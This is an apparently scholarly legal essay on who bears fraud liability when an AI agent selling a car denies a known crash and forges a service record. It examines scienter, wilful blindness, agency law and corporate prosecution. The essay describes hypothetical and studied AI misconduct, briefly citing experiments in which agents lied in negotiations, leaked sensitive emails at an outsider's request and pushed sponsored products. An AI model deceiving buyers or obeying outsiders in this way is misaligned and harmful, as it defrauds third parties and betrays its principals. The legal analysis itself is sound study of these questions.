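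The buyers argued that the court should treat the owner and the estate agent as one person, who knew about the defects and made the statement anyway. The Court of Appeal refused because neither man had been dishonest, and combining one man's knowledge with the other's statement did not amount to dishonesty. The result would have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the estate agent ignorant so that he would unknowingly mislead buyers. A car seller would be doing much the same if she deleted the repair invoice before giving an AI agent access to her email, hoping it would describe the car as undamaged.

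The woman did nothing of the kind, so her position closely matches the owner's. She knew about the defect but did not know of the statement or arrange for anyone to make it. A court that followed *Armstrong* would not find her personally dishonest.

The software is harder to compare to the estate agent, because he knew nothing about the defects and the software had opened the invoice. If the estate agent had known the truth and lied, he would have committed fraud himself. The court would then have had to decide only whether the owner was responsible for his fraud, without combining two people's states of mind. *Armstrong* therefore protects the woman fully only if a court regards the software as having no state of mind, or an innocent one. The buyer's lawyer would argue that the software's records contained both the truth and the lie, and the woman's lawyer would answer that records do not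 amount to a mind.

The technical evidence could settle this argument. If the agent compressed its notes and lost the detail about the crash before it wrote to the buyer, the facts are almost exactly those of *Armstrong*, because the woman knew about the crash and the agent described the car without that information.

### Wilful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can still be found to have known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the evidence was enough to show wilful blindness to the patent. Under that decision, defendants are wilfully blind if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The case was civil,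 but the court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, where judges now regularly use the same test.

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, is a little easier for prosecutors to satisfy. Under its rule, which Gervais and Nay quote, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Prosecutors don't also have to prove that he deliberately avoided learning the fact.

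If the woman swiped away the notification of the buyer's message about the car's clean history, *Global-Tech* would require that she thought it highly probable that the agent had misled him, not just that she felt uneasy. The buyer's words are strong evidence that she thought so if they appeared on her screen. Swiping them away was a deliberate action, but a slight one, and her lawyer would point out that people dismiss dozens of notifications a day. The case against her would be much stronger if she had then set the app to stop showing her the agent's conversations.

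The timing of the notification also matters. If she saw it before the buyer paid, she let him hand over $14,000 when she had good reason to think he had been deceived. If it arrived a week after the sale, her blindness can't make her guilty of a fraud that was already complete, although it might affect whether she can keep the money.

The product manager could be wilfully blind on a larger scale. A manager who reads six complaints about false accident histories and then sends all further complaints to a folder that nobody opens probably satisfies both parts of the test. Mukherjee and Chang also raise the possibility of wilful blindness to warnings from a machine. If the app flags certain messages as possible false claims, a manager who turns the alerts off because they delay sales has deliberately avoided the truth.

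Gervais and Nay go further, suggesting that a court might infer guilty knowledge when people decline to run available tests of how an opaque system behaves under stress. This is difficult to reconcile with *Global-Tech*. Failing to run a test is not obviously a deliberate action to avoid knowledge, and a manager who never thought about the risk doesn't believe it is highly probable. The inference is much more reasonable if an employee proposed the test and the manager cancelled it for fear of the results.

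### Recklessness in using an agent known to deceive

Recklessness is usually easier to prove than wilful blindness, because the defendant need only have been aware of a serious risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay would apply this standard to the decision to deploy an AI system, not only to the moment it causes harm. A manager who knows that an agent invents facts in negotiations, and releases it without safeguards, is taking a risk with buyers' money even if the manager never learns of any particular buyer.

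This argument is difficult to apply to fraud because the reckless person in *Derry v Peek* makes a statement without caring whether it is true. The manager said nothing about the car, but didn't care whether software would say false things about it. A court could reasonably treat the two as equivalent, since the manager knows that the agent will describe cars to buyers and doesn't care whether the descriptions are true. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of deceit, which covers recklessness about the truth of an AI system's output, seems to allow this. But it would extend the older cases, and the buyer would still have to show that the manager intended someone to believe the output.

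Prosecutors have found it hard to convict the makers of dangerous technology of recklessness, even after deaths. In a case Just Security discusses, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the car company or its engineers.

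*People v Knoller* (2007) shows the kind of evidence that can be enough to prove awareness of a risk. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control in about 30 earlier incidents. The California Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. An app manager who had received 30 complaints about invented service records would have had warnings as specific as Knoller's.

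These comparisons have limited value for the car sale because they concern killings, and legislatures have expressly made recklessness enough for some forms of homicide. Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud, so proving recklessness helps a prosecutor only in courts that accept indifference to the truth as a form of fraudulent intent. It helps a buyer more in a civil suit, where recklessness about the truth has long been enough.

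If an agent makes many sales, a manager who knows how often it lies can be practically certain that it will deceive some buyers, even if it lies only rarely. In tort law, a person who is substantially certain that harm will follow may count as intending it. But a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in its volume on physical and emotional harm, would limit that rule to defendants who know that harm will come to a particular person or to someone in a small group. Without such a limit, a carmaker that knows some drivers will die in its cars would count as intending their deaths. The same reasoning protects the engineer, who may know that a model used by millions of people will sometimes lie. It protects a manager less if the lies make the app profitable, because the manager then has a reason to want them.

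The effect of all these rules depends on how much each person knew and what he or she did about it.

| What the person did | The woman | The product manager | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took sensible care | Gave the agent a written description that mentioned the crash: no fraud | Tested for false claims and blocked those that appeared: no fraud | Trained the model against deception and told the app about remaining failures: no fraud |
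| Set a goal and didn't check | Careless at most, unless she knew that such agents lie | Possibly reckless if the manager knew that the agent deceived people; otherwise negligent at most | Probably not reckless without knowledge of how the app would use the model |
| Suspected lies and avoided the truth | Wilfully blind if she thought a lie highly probable before the buyer paid | Wilfully blind if complaints or alerts pointed to false statements and the manager shut them off | Possibly wilfully blind, but only with strong evidence about this app or similar ones |

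Most disputes will probably concern people who set a goal and didn't check how the agent pursued it. Two product managers might write the same instruction and read the same number of messages, yet only the one who had read a report on deceptive agents might be liable for fraud. Rules that depend on what a person actually knew naturally produce this result, but they also give managers a reason not to read such reports. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces that incentive only for people who already suspect what they will find.

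### The responsibility gap

Krook argues that cases like this one reveal a *responsibility gap*, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict or control. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. In his analysis, the user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it and the agent cannot be guilty of anything. He thinks this is unjust to the victims and leaves nobody with a reason to prevent the crime.

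Krook examines five scenarios with four possible defendants in each, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, where a user sets out to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the remaining nine the party is not liable. These figures overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which no prosecutor could convict in any scenario. Krook's assumption that the developer could not foresee the crime is also harder to accept now that researchers have watched agents lie to close deals. But foresight alone doesn't prove an intent to defraud, so his central point still holds for wire fraud, where nobody is guilty if everyone was honest.

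An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq reaches a similar conclusion about American law. In its main example, a struggling hospital tells an agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent begins to assign false billing codes, so the government overpays. Federal health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and nobody in the example did, though the staff were at worst negligent. Prosecutors also could not simply hold a manager responsible for the agent's acts, because American courts have generally held that due process forbids serious criminal punishment without some personal blame.

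Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same article notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent.

The evidence for the gap is mostly hypothetical cases in which the writer stipulates that nobody suspected anything. In a real investigation, emails, complaints and test results might show that somebody did. Civil law also gives victims several claims that don't depend on intent, and the Mondaq article predicts that prosecutors will turn to civil statutes in the meantime. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal law and in the civil claim of fraud.

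Closing the gap with criminal law could be harsh. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, partly by analogy with a 1971 English statute that makes keepers of dangerous animals liable for the damage the animals do. The Mondaq article suggests that legislatures could reduce the mental element of some crimes to negligence or remove it. Under a strict liability offence, the woman could commit a crime by using a popular app as its maker intended. The animals statute makes keepers pay compensation, which is much easier to justify without fault than a conviction.

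### Replacing intent or finding other evidence of it

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that when AI is involved, the law should use objective standards, such as whether someone behaved reasonably, instead of looking for intent. They fear that rules based on intention will give people immunity for harm done through software that has no intentions. In a shorter version for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, they stress that the programs are not the responsible actors. A court would judge the people and companies that use them.

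An objective standard would make the car sale much simpler. A judge would ask whether a reasonable product manager would have tested the agent for false claims, and could ignore what the actual manager believed. But the result would no longer be fraud in the traditional sense. The Court of Appeal had found the tramway directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief, and the House of Lords reversed that decision because a belief can be honest even if it is unreasonable. A finding of fraud damages a person's reputation and can lead to punitive damages in many American states, so an objective standard is easier to defend if it is used only to decide who should bear the buyer's $5,000 loss.

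Gervais and Nay disagree that intent has to disappear. In their view, legal intent has never described what happens inside a mind. They cite *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court held a man to a contract to sell his farm although he said he had signed it as a joke. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. They would do so more readily in tort than in criminal law, where they reject the idea that a machine can be guilty.

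They propose five factors: how independently the system acted, whether it persisted towards a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and how risky the setting was. The selling agent would score highly on independence and persistence, since it chose its own methods and kept working towards a sale. Its score on reliance would depend on how the app presented it to buyers. It would score lower on risk, because selling a used car is less sensitive than giving medical advice or talking to children.

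Opacity is an odd factor to include, because a message isn't more likely to be intentional when nobody can explain why the agent sent it. The lack of an explanation may be a good reason to make the app produce more evidence. A more serious objection is that the intent must eventually be attributed to somebody. Some critics fear that Gervais and Nay's approach would turn AI systems into legal persons, and Gervais and Nay reply that responsibility always stays with a human or corporate principal. That reassures people who worry about rights for software, but it doesn't protect an innocent user. If a court treated the agent's lie as intentional and then attributed it to the woman, she would be liable for fraud without having been dishonest. That may be an acceptable way to decide who pays, but it would be more honest to call it a form of strict liability.

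Mukherjee and Chang still look for human fault but propose a new way to find evidence of it. Under their *operational agency* approach, a court would examine three features of an AI system. The goals its builders designed it to pursue (its goal-directedness) would be evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would be evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards would show how much care they took. If the app's own risk scores had marked a message as probably false, the people who ran the app could hardly claim that nobody could have known. But if the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound, nobody would be at fault.

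This method uses evidence that lawyers can actually obtain, such as training objectives, logs and filters, but it is much better at proving negligence than fraud. The makers of an honest app and a dishonest one would both tell a selling agent to get a good price, so a court couldn't tell from the goal alone which of them wanted lies. Mukherjee and Chang similarly think that building a system to maximise engagement at all costs might point to recklessness or negligence rather than a specific intent. Showing what the builders should have learned from a risk score also doesn't prove what they knew. Some behaviour may not result from anyone's design choice, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that new and unexpected behaviour may be hard to trace to one. The woman designed nothing and saw no logs, so the only evidence their method would produce about her is her request to sell the car this week for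 as much as possible.

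## Charging the agent's lie to the user or the deployer: respondeat superior and agency law

Courts have long made employers pay for fraud committed by their clerks and salesmen, whether or not the employers knew about it. If the same rules applied to AI agents, the buyer could recover his $5,000 without proving that the woman, the product manager or the engineer had a guilty state of mind.

### If the agent were human

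In the business variant, suppose the dealer employs a salesman instead of using software. The salesman reads the repair invoice, tells the buyer that the car was never in an accident and forges a service record. He is personally liable for fraud, but the buyer would rather sue the dealer, which is more likely to be able to pay.

American courts often begin with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, that is, while doing assigned work or acting under the employer's control. An employee leaves that scope by starting an independent course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call this a *frolic*, as opposed to a *detour*, which is a small deviation that remains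 part of the job. "Frolic" comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had merely gone out of his way on his master's business, but not if he was on a frolic of his own.

The salesman's lie is clearly within the scope of his employment, because his job was to sell cars and he lied to sell one. He may also have wanted a commission, but an employee with mixed motives is still serving the employer. Privately selling the buyer a car that belonged to the salesman's brother would have been a frolic. The nearest equivalent for software is what Yao calls autonomous drift.

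A private seller who uses a human broker, by contrast, usually isn't the broker's employer. Under section 7.07, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. A broker who decides for himself how to advertise the car and persuade buyers is an *independent contractor*, and people who hire independent contractors generally aren't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Whether she pays the agent makes no difference. If her nephew sold the car as a favour and she had the right to direct how he did it, she could be liable as his employer.

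The buyer could still sue her under section 7.08, which also covers independent contractors. It makes a principal liable for fraud that an agent commits while dealing with someone under *apparent authority*. An agent has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for her. If the woman lets a broker show the car and negotiate the price, a buyer can reasonably assume that he may also answer questions about its history, so she would probably be liable for his denial of the crash.

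Legislatures sometimes reject this result. Under a Texas statute on real estate brokers, a party to a sale is not liable for a broker's misrepresentation unless that party knew it was false and failed to say so.

The leading English case is *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912). Emily Lloyd, a widow, consulted a firm of solicitors about the low income from two cottages she owned. The firm's managing clerk advised her to sell them and tricked her into signing papers that transferred them to him, then disposed of them and kept the money. The firm's only partner knew nothing of the fraud and gained nothing from it, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients on the firm's behalf. A car buyer deceived by the seller's broker would have an easier case than Lloyd, because the broker's lie benefited the seller.

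In *Bartenwerfer v Buckley* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an innocent woman still owed a debt for her business partner's fraud after filing for bankruptcy. Kate and David Bartenwerfer renovated a house in San Francisco and sold it as business partners. David ran the project, and Kate was largely uninvolved. The buyer, Kieran Buckley, found defects they had not disclosed, including a leaking roof and a missing fire escape, and won more than $200,000 from them in state court. The couple then filed for bankruptcy, which normally cancels debts, but not those for money obtained by fraud. The bankruptcy court found that Kate hadn't known about David's deception, but the Supreme Court reasoned that the fraud exception depends on how the debtor got the money, not on who committed the fraud.

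If a human broker had lied for the woman, she might therefore still owe the buyer $5,000 after going bankrupt. But Kate was already liable under California law before the bankruptcy statute applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a concurrence that the Bartenwerfers were partners and that the court wasn't considering fraud by someone with no partnership or agency relationship to the debtor. So the buyer of the car would first have to establish that the woman was legally responsible for what the software wrote.

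### Why software does not fit the rule

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another person, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Software is not a legal person and cannot legally consent. According to a comment on section 1.04, a computer program cannot be an agent and is at present only an instrument of the person who uses it. Under the same comment, if the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody expected, the user's liability is the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument.

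The drafters wrote that comment in 2006, long before software could bargain with strangers, but it is still a serious obstacle for the buyer. If a car's odometer breaks and shows 40,000 miles instead of 90,000, an owner who honestly repeats the figure has not committed fraud. On this view, the woman's agent is also a faulty instrument, though a much more complex one, so she has not committed fraud either.

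Vicarious liability also fails because it makes one person liable for a tort that another has committed, and software cannot commit a tort. The agent must have committed a wrong even when the agent is human. In *Armstrong v Strain*, the owner of a bungalow escaped liability because his estate agent had been honest. Prosecutors face the same difficulty when they try to convict a company through respondeat superior.

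Section 7.04 offers a partial way around it. A principal who actually authorised the agent's conduct can be liable even though the agent did nothing wrong, as long as the principal would have been liable for doing the same thing personally. The section would apply to a dishonest seller who uses a trusting nephew to repeat a lie. But the woman did not authorise the lie, and if she had sent the messages herself without knowing they were false, she would not have committed fraud.

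The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about English law in its final statement, published on 7 July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026), the Taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. An employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI. For example, if a salesman at the dealership had seen the agent's messages and carelessly let them go out, the dealer might be liable for his negligence.

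The final statement adds an exception for *non-delegable duties*, which a person remains responsible for even after handing the task to someone else. Examples are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A hospital would probably be liable if its AI harmed a patient, even if it had not been negligent in using the AI. The exception is unlikely to help the car buyer, because a car seller doesn't ordinarily owe the buyer a comparable duty of protection.

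The statement does not bind judges, but they may well follow it. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. According to Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The car sale is a borderline case because no human set out to cheat the buyer, but the false messages look like deliberate deception.

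### Applying the rule by analogy

Some scholars would apply respondeat superior to AI agents anyway. In a 2020 article, Anat Lior proposes that the law treat AI systems as agents without making them legal persons, so that the people they serve are liable for the harm the systems cause. Cheong, Hua and colleagues reject this idea in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, but they explain its appeal. An employer is liable for what employees do only when they act within the scope of their work. With a similar limit for AI, a company would be liable for harm it couldn't foresee, but not for everything its software did.

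In the car sale, a court applying the analogy would ask how the law would treat a human who had done the same things. A salesman who had read the invoice and then denied the crash would have committed fraud, so the court would treat the agent's messages as fraudulent and make the dealer pay. The buyer would have to prove what was in the agent's records when it wrote the denial, but not what anyone at the dealership was thinking. If the agent had lost the detail about the crash when it compressed its notes, it would be treated like a salesman who had honestly forgotten, and the fraud claim would fail.

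The best argument for treating an AI agent like an employee is that it holds competitors to the same rule. If a car dealer employs salesmen, it must compensate every customer they defraud. If a competing dealer replaced its salesmen with an AI agent that made the same false statements, its customers would have no claim for fraud without the analogy unless they could find a guilty human. It is hard to see why replacing salesmen with an AI agent should free a dealer from that liability.

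In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also draws on agency law, but more cautiously. He discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on an online retail platform from an investment of $100,000, and asks whether that instruction has implicit limits. Under agency law, a human agent has authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, and few sellers want their agents to forge documents. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents in line, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions that people can't interpret. He treats agency law as a good guide to the problems and argues that solving them will take new legal and technical infrastructure.

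In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They think applying that law directly to software is the wrong way to manage it. Part of their solution relies on application programming interfaces, which let one program make requests of another and can refuse requests that the agent has no authority to make. For instance, a resale app could fill in the accident history from the car's documents and give the agent no way to change it. The method is less useful for free text, because an agent that can write whatever it likes to a buyer can still make false statements.

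Cheong and colleagues object, more basically, that agency law presumes a single principal and a single agent, whereas the companies that train, host and configure an AI agent all influence what it does for its user. They also point out that liability cannot discipline software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. This second point is a weak objection to respondeat superior, because employees often can't pay large judgments either, and one of the rule's main purposes is to give employers a reason to supervise them.

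Their objection to the test for scope of employment is better. Courts decide whether an employee was on a frolic, and so outside the scope of employment, partly by looking at human failings and personal motives. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves and damaged the dry dock holding it. The court held the government liable because some misbehaviour by sailors going to and from their ship was foreseeable. Software doesn't have the same failings or motives. If a frolic requires a private purpose, an AI agent may never go on one, and its principal would then be liable for more than an employer is.

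A court could deal with this by asking whose goal the conduct served. Cheong and colleagues describe an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data because someone other than the owner had called the request urgent. An agent hijacked by an outsider no longer pursues its user's goal, so its conduct resembles a frolic. The car sale doesn't raise this difficulty, because the false statements helped achieve exactly what the user had asked for. It would be an easy case if the agent were human.

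### Treating the statement as the company's own

A court can avoid the question of agency by holding that the company itself made the statement. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

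The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the correct policy on another page, because he had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. The car buyer could similarly argue that they had no reason to know that some of the dealer's messages were more reliable than others.

But Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not fraud, and he won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It supports treating an agent's messages as the dealer's own, but doesn't settle whether the dealer was dishonest.

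A German court went further in a case about Google. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" saw a summary written by Google's AI. According to the summary, the publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One of the sources it cited did not mention the publisher.

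On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was displaying information from other websites. Under German case law, a search engine that only shows links usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the summary was Google's own statement. The AI had evaluated the sources, organised the answer in its own way and made claims that none of them contained. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

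The court was also unpersuaded by the argument that users know they should check what an AI writes. The summary made sense without further reading and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and people would have little use for such summaries if they had to verify each one.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups the Munich ruling with decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as part of a trend. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That may be too broad, because the courts relied on different branches of law, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The law firm SKW Schwarz also notes that the Munich court and another court took different approaches. The Munich order was only interim, and Security Management reports that Google has said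 it will appeal.

The remedy matters even more for the car buyer, who wants $5,000. In LG München I (2026), the publisher wanted Google to stop infringing its rights, and the German text of the judgment makes clear that a court can order this without finding any fault. But the German Civil Code generally requires intent or negligence before a defendant must pay damages for this kind of wrong. Even if a court treats the agent's denial of the crash as the dealer's own statement, the buyer must still prove scienter to win a fraud claim.

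The Munich court's reasoning also fits a company much better than it fits the woman. She did not introduce the AI to anyone, and her only influence over how it worked was one sentence of instruction. On that reasoning, the denial of the crash looks more like the resale app's statement than hers.

The UK taskforce draws a similar line, according to Freshfields. It thinks a person is more likely to be liable for an AI's statements if they present a chatbot as communicating on their behalf, adopt its output or publish it without adequate oversight. On defamation, it also thinks liability is more likely for someone who deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A dealer that lets an agent answer its customers fits both descriptions. The woman arguably presented the agent as speaking for her, but she wasn't in business.

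### Who counts as the principal

If a court applies agency law by analogy, it has to decide whose agent the software was. The test for distinguishing employees from independent contractors is a reasonable place to start. Courts look mainly at who has the right to control the details of the work, but also at who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts, how the worker is paid and whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business.

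The woman controlled very little. She chose the goal, gave access to her email and agreed to a commission on a single sale. The app's operator wrote the standing instructions, supplied the tools and could withdraw the agent at any time, and selling other people's cars was its regular business. By these measures, the operator resembles an employer and the woman resembles a customer of a brokerage firm. The dealer fills both roles, so its position is much simpler.

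Agency law applies less clearly to the laboratory. A laboratory can keep changing a model after companies have started using it, whereas a college that taught a salesman to negotiate loses its influence over him when he leaves and is not sued if he later lies about a car. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law has no adequate tools for the laboratory's kind of influence. She uses the term *shadow principals* for the companies that design, build and market AI agents, which have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what an agent does, even though it is supposed to act for its user. The definition covers the resale app at least as well as the laboratory. Lee wants to adapt agency law to include such companies rather than abandon it.

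Hidden influence is most worrying when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In the car sale, the woman and the app's company both wanted a high price, and the buyer was the person at risk. The company's influence is therefore a reason to make it pay the buyer, but that influence doesn't show that the agent had stopped working for the woman.

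Courts can hold two employers liable for the same worker's wrong. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate whom one company had supplied to work under another company's fitter damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. The English Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable because both had been entitled to control him. American courts have similar rules for borrowed employees. A court that treated the AI agent like a shared worker could hold both the app's deployer and the woman liable, although her right to control the agent was weak.

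The company behind the app might also be the woman's agent, since a company, unlike software, is a legal person. Frankfurt Kurnit discuss *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a supplier of AI screening tools, on the theory that it was the agent of the employers that used them. The app's terms of service will probably deny that the company is an agent, but under section 1.02 of the Restatement, courts look at the actual relationship, not at what the parties call it.

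If the company behind the app is the woman's agent, ordinary agency law could make her liable for its fraud, as it would for a human broker's. But the buyer would first have to show that the company committed fraud. That would take either a dishonest employee or a court willing to attribute the software's lie to the company, and only the attribution would require new law.

Apparent authority depends on what the buyer saw. If the messages came from the woman's account and began "I've owned this car since 2019", he may not have known he was dealing with an agent. A court might then treat the messages as her own statements, though she still wouldn't have known they were false. If the app had placed a notice above each message saying that an AI wrote it and the seller had not checked it, the buyer would have had less reason to think she vouched for every statement. A notice only in the app's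 terms of service would have much less effect, since he may never have read them.

### An instruction not to lie

The app or the dealer might have told the agent never to make false statements about a car. For human employees, such an instruction usually makes no difference to vicarious liability, because otherwise any employer could avoid liability by issuing one. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed orders not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across a rival's path and overturned it. The company had to pay because he was doing his job, driving a bus to win passengers, even though he did it in a way the company had forbidden.

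The reasoning applies at least as strongly to software. A deployer can add an instruction in a few seconds, but the agent may not follow it. Cheong and colleagues review research showing that models follow instructions less reliably when they work as agents, particularly when they have many instructions or a long conversation. An instruction alone therefore does little to protect buyers, although it is still useful evidence of the deployer's own intent.

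Courts distinguish between banning certain ways of doing a job and limiting what the job includes. The dealer might tell the agent to discuss only price and delivery, and to pass every question about a car's condition to a member of staff. Denying the crash would then fall outside the agent's assigned work. But a limit the buyer doesn't know about generally doesn't defeat apparent authority. He would reasonably expect an agent that negotiates the price of a car to be able to say whether the car had been in a crash.

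A deployer can build limits into its software, which an employer can't do with a human salesman. For example, it can block any message about accident history until an employee approves it. If the agent can still send the lie without approval, the deployer is in much the same position as the bus company with its printed orders.

### Who would pay in each variant

The results depend mainly on whether a court treats the AI agent as a tool or extends the rules for human agents to it.

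| Party | If a human agent had lied | If the AI agent is only a tool | If a court applies agency law by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman (user) | Probably liable through apparent authority | Not liable for fraud | Possibly liable |
| The resale app (deployer) | Liable as the employer | Liable for fraud only if someone there had scienter | Probably liable |
| The dealer (user and deployer) | Liable as the employer | Liable for fraud only if someone there had scienter, though the statement may count as its own | Liable |
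| The laboratory (developer) | Not liable for having trained the salesman | Not liable for fraud without scienter | Probably not liable |

Under current law, the tool view is the more likely starting point in both the United States and England. The buyer's fraud claim would then fail in either variant if everyone was honest. Companies might still be liable for carelessness. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK taskforce expects a developer's risk of liability to increase with what the system can do without human input.

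The argument for extending agency law is strongest against the dealer, which chose to replace a salesman with an agent, controlled how the agent worked and profited from every sale. The dealer can also spread the cost. If the agent deceives one buyer in 100 and each deceived buyer loses $5,000, the average cost is $50 per car, which the dealer can add to its prices or reduce by improving the agent. After compensating this buyer, the dealer would be left with $9,000, the same as in an honest sale.

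The woman made only one sale, so she cannot spread the cost of compensating the buyer across others. If she alone had to compensate the buyer, she would keep $8,300 of the $13,300 she received. An honest sale would have left her with $8,550, so she would be $250 worse off, which is the extra commission the app earned from the lie. A court could reasonably hesitate to extend to her a rule that developed mostly around businesses, even though she would probably be liable if a human broker had told the same lie. Her position would change if she learned the truth and decided to keep the money, because a principal can *ratify* an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits.

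If a court looks for an employer for the agent in the consumer variant, the company behind the app is the obvious choice. It controlled the agent's instructions and tools, sold many cars through it and took a share of each price. The company would struggle to argue that it was only a neutral platform, because it supplied the negotiator and didn't just carry messages between two people.

Respondeat superior and apparent authority both fit the laboratory poorly. It had some control over how the agent tended to behave but none over this sale, and it did not present the agent to the buyer as its representative. If the laboratory had offered its own selling agent directly to the public, it would be in the same position as the app.

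## Prosecuting a company when only its software lied

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts convict companies by treating an employee's intent as the company's. If a salesman had denied the crash and forged the service record, a federal prosecutor could have charged both him and the dealer with wire fraud. If only software was responsible for the messages, the prosecutor has a much weaker case, although a consumer regulator may still be able to act.

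### The rule for employees

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents to keep the shippers from sending the sugar by water, though federal law prohibited such rebates. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The company was fined $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000.

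The railway argued that fining it would punish its shareholders, who had not authorised any crime. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that companies already had to pay damages for wrongs their agents committed at work, even against express orders, and that charging a company with its agents' "knowledge and purposes" went only a step further. The Court also reasoned that the law against rebates had been ineffective while only individuals faced punishment and the railways kept the benefit.

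Prosecutors today must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime, including the required mental state, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026). The employee must also have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The lying salesman meets all these conditions.

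The agent's conduct would meet the scope and benefit conditions, because its job was to write to buyers and the lie brought the dealer an extra $5,000. But if everyone at the dealership was honest, there is no guilty intent to attribute to the company. Mukherjee and Chang point out that corporate criminal liability still requires a culpable human. The court in 1909 reasoned that a company "can only act through its agents and officers", which was true of a railway at the time but isn't true of a dealer whose software negotiates with customers.

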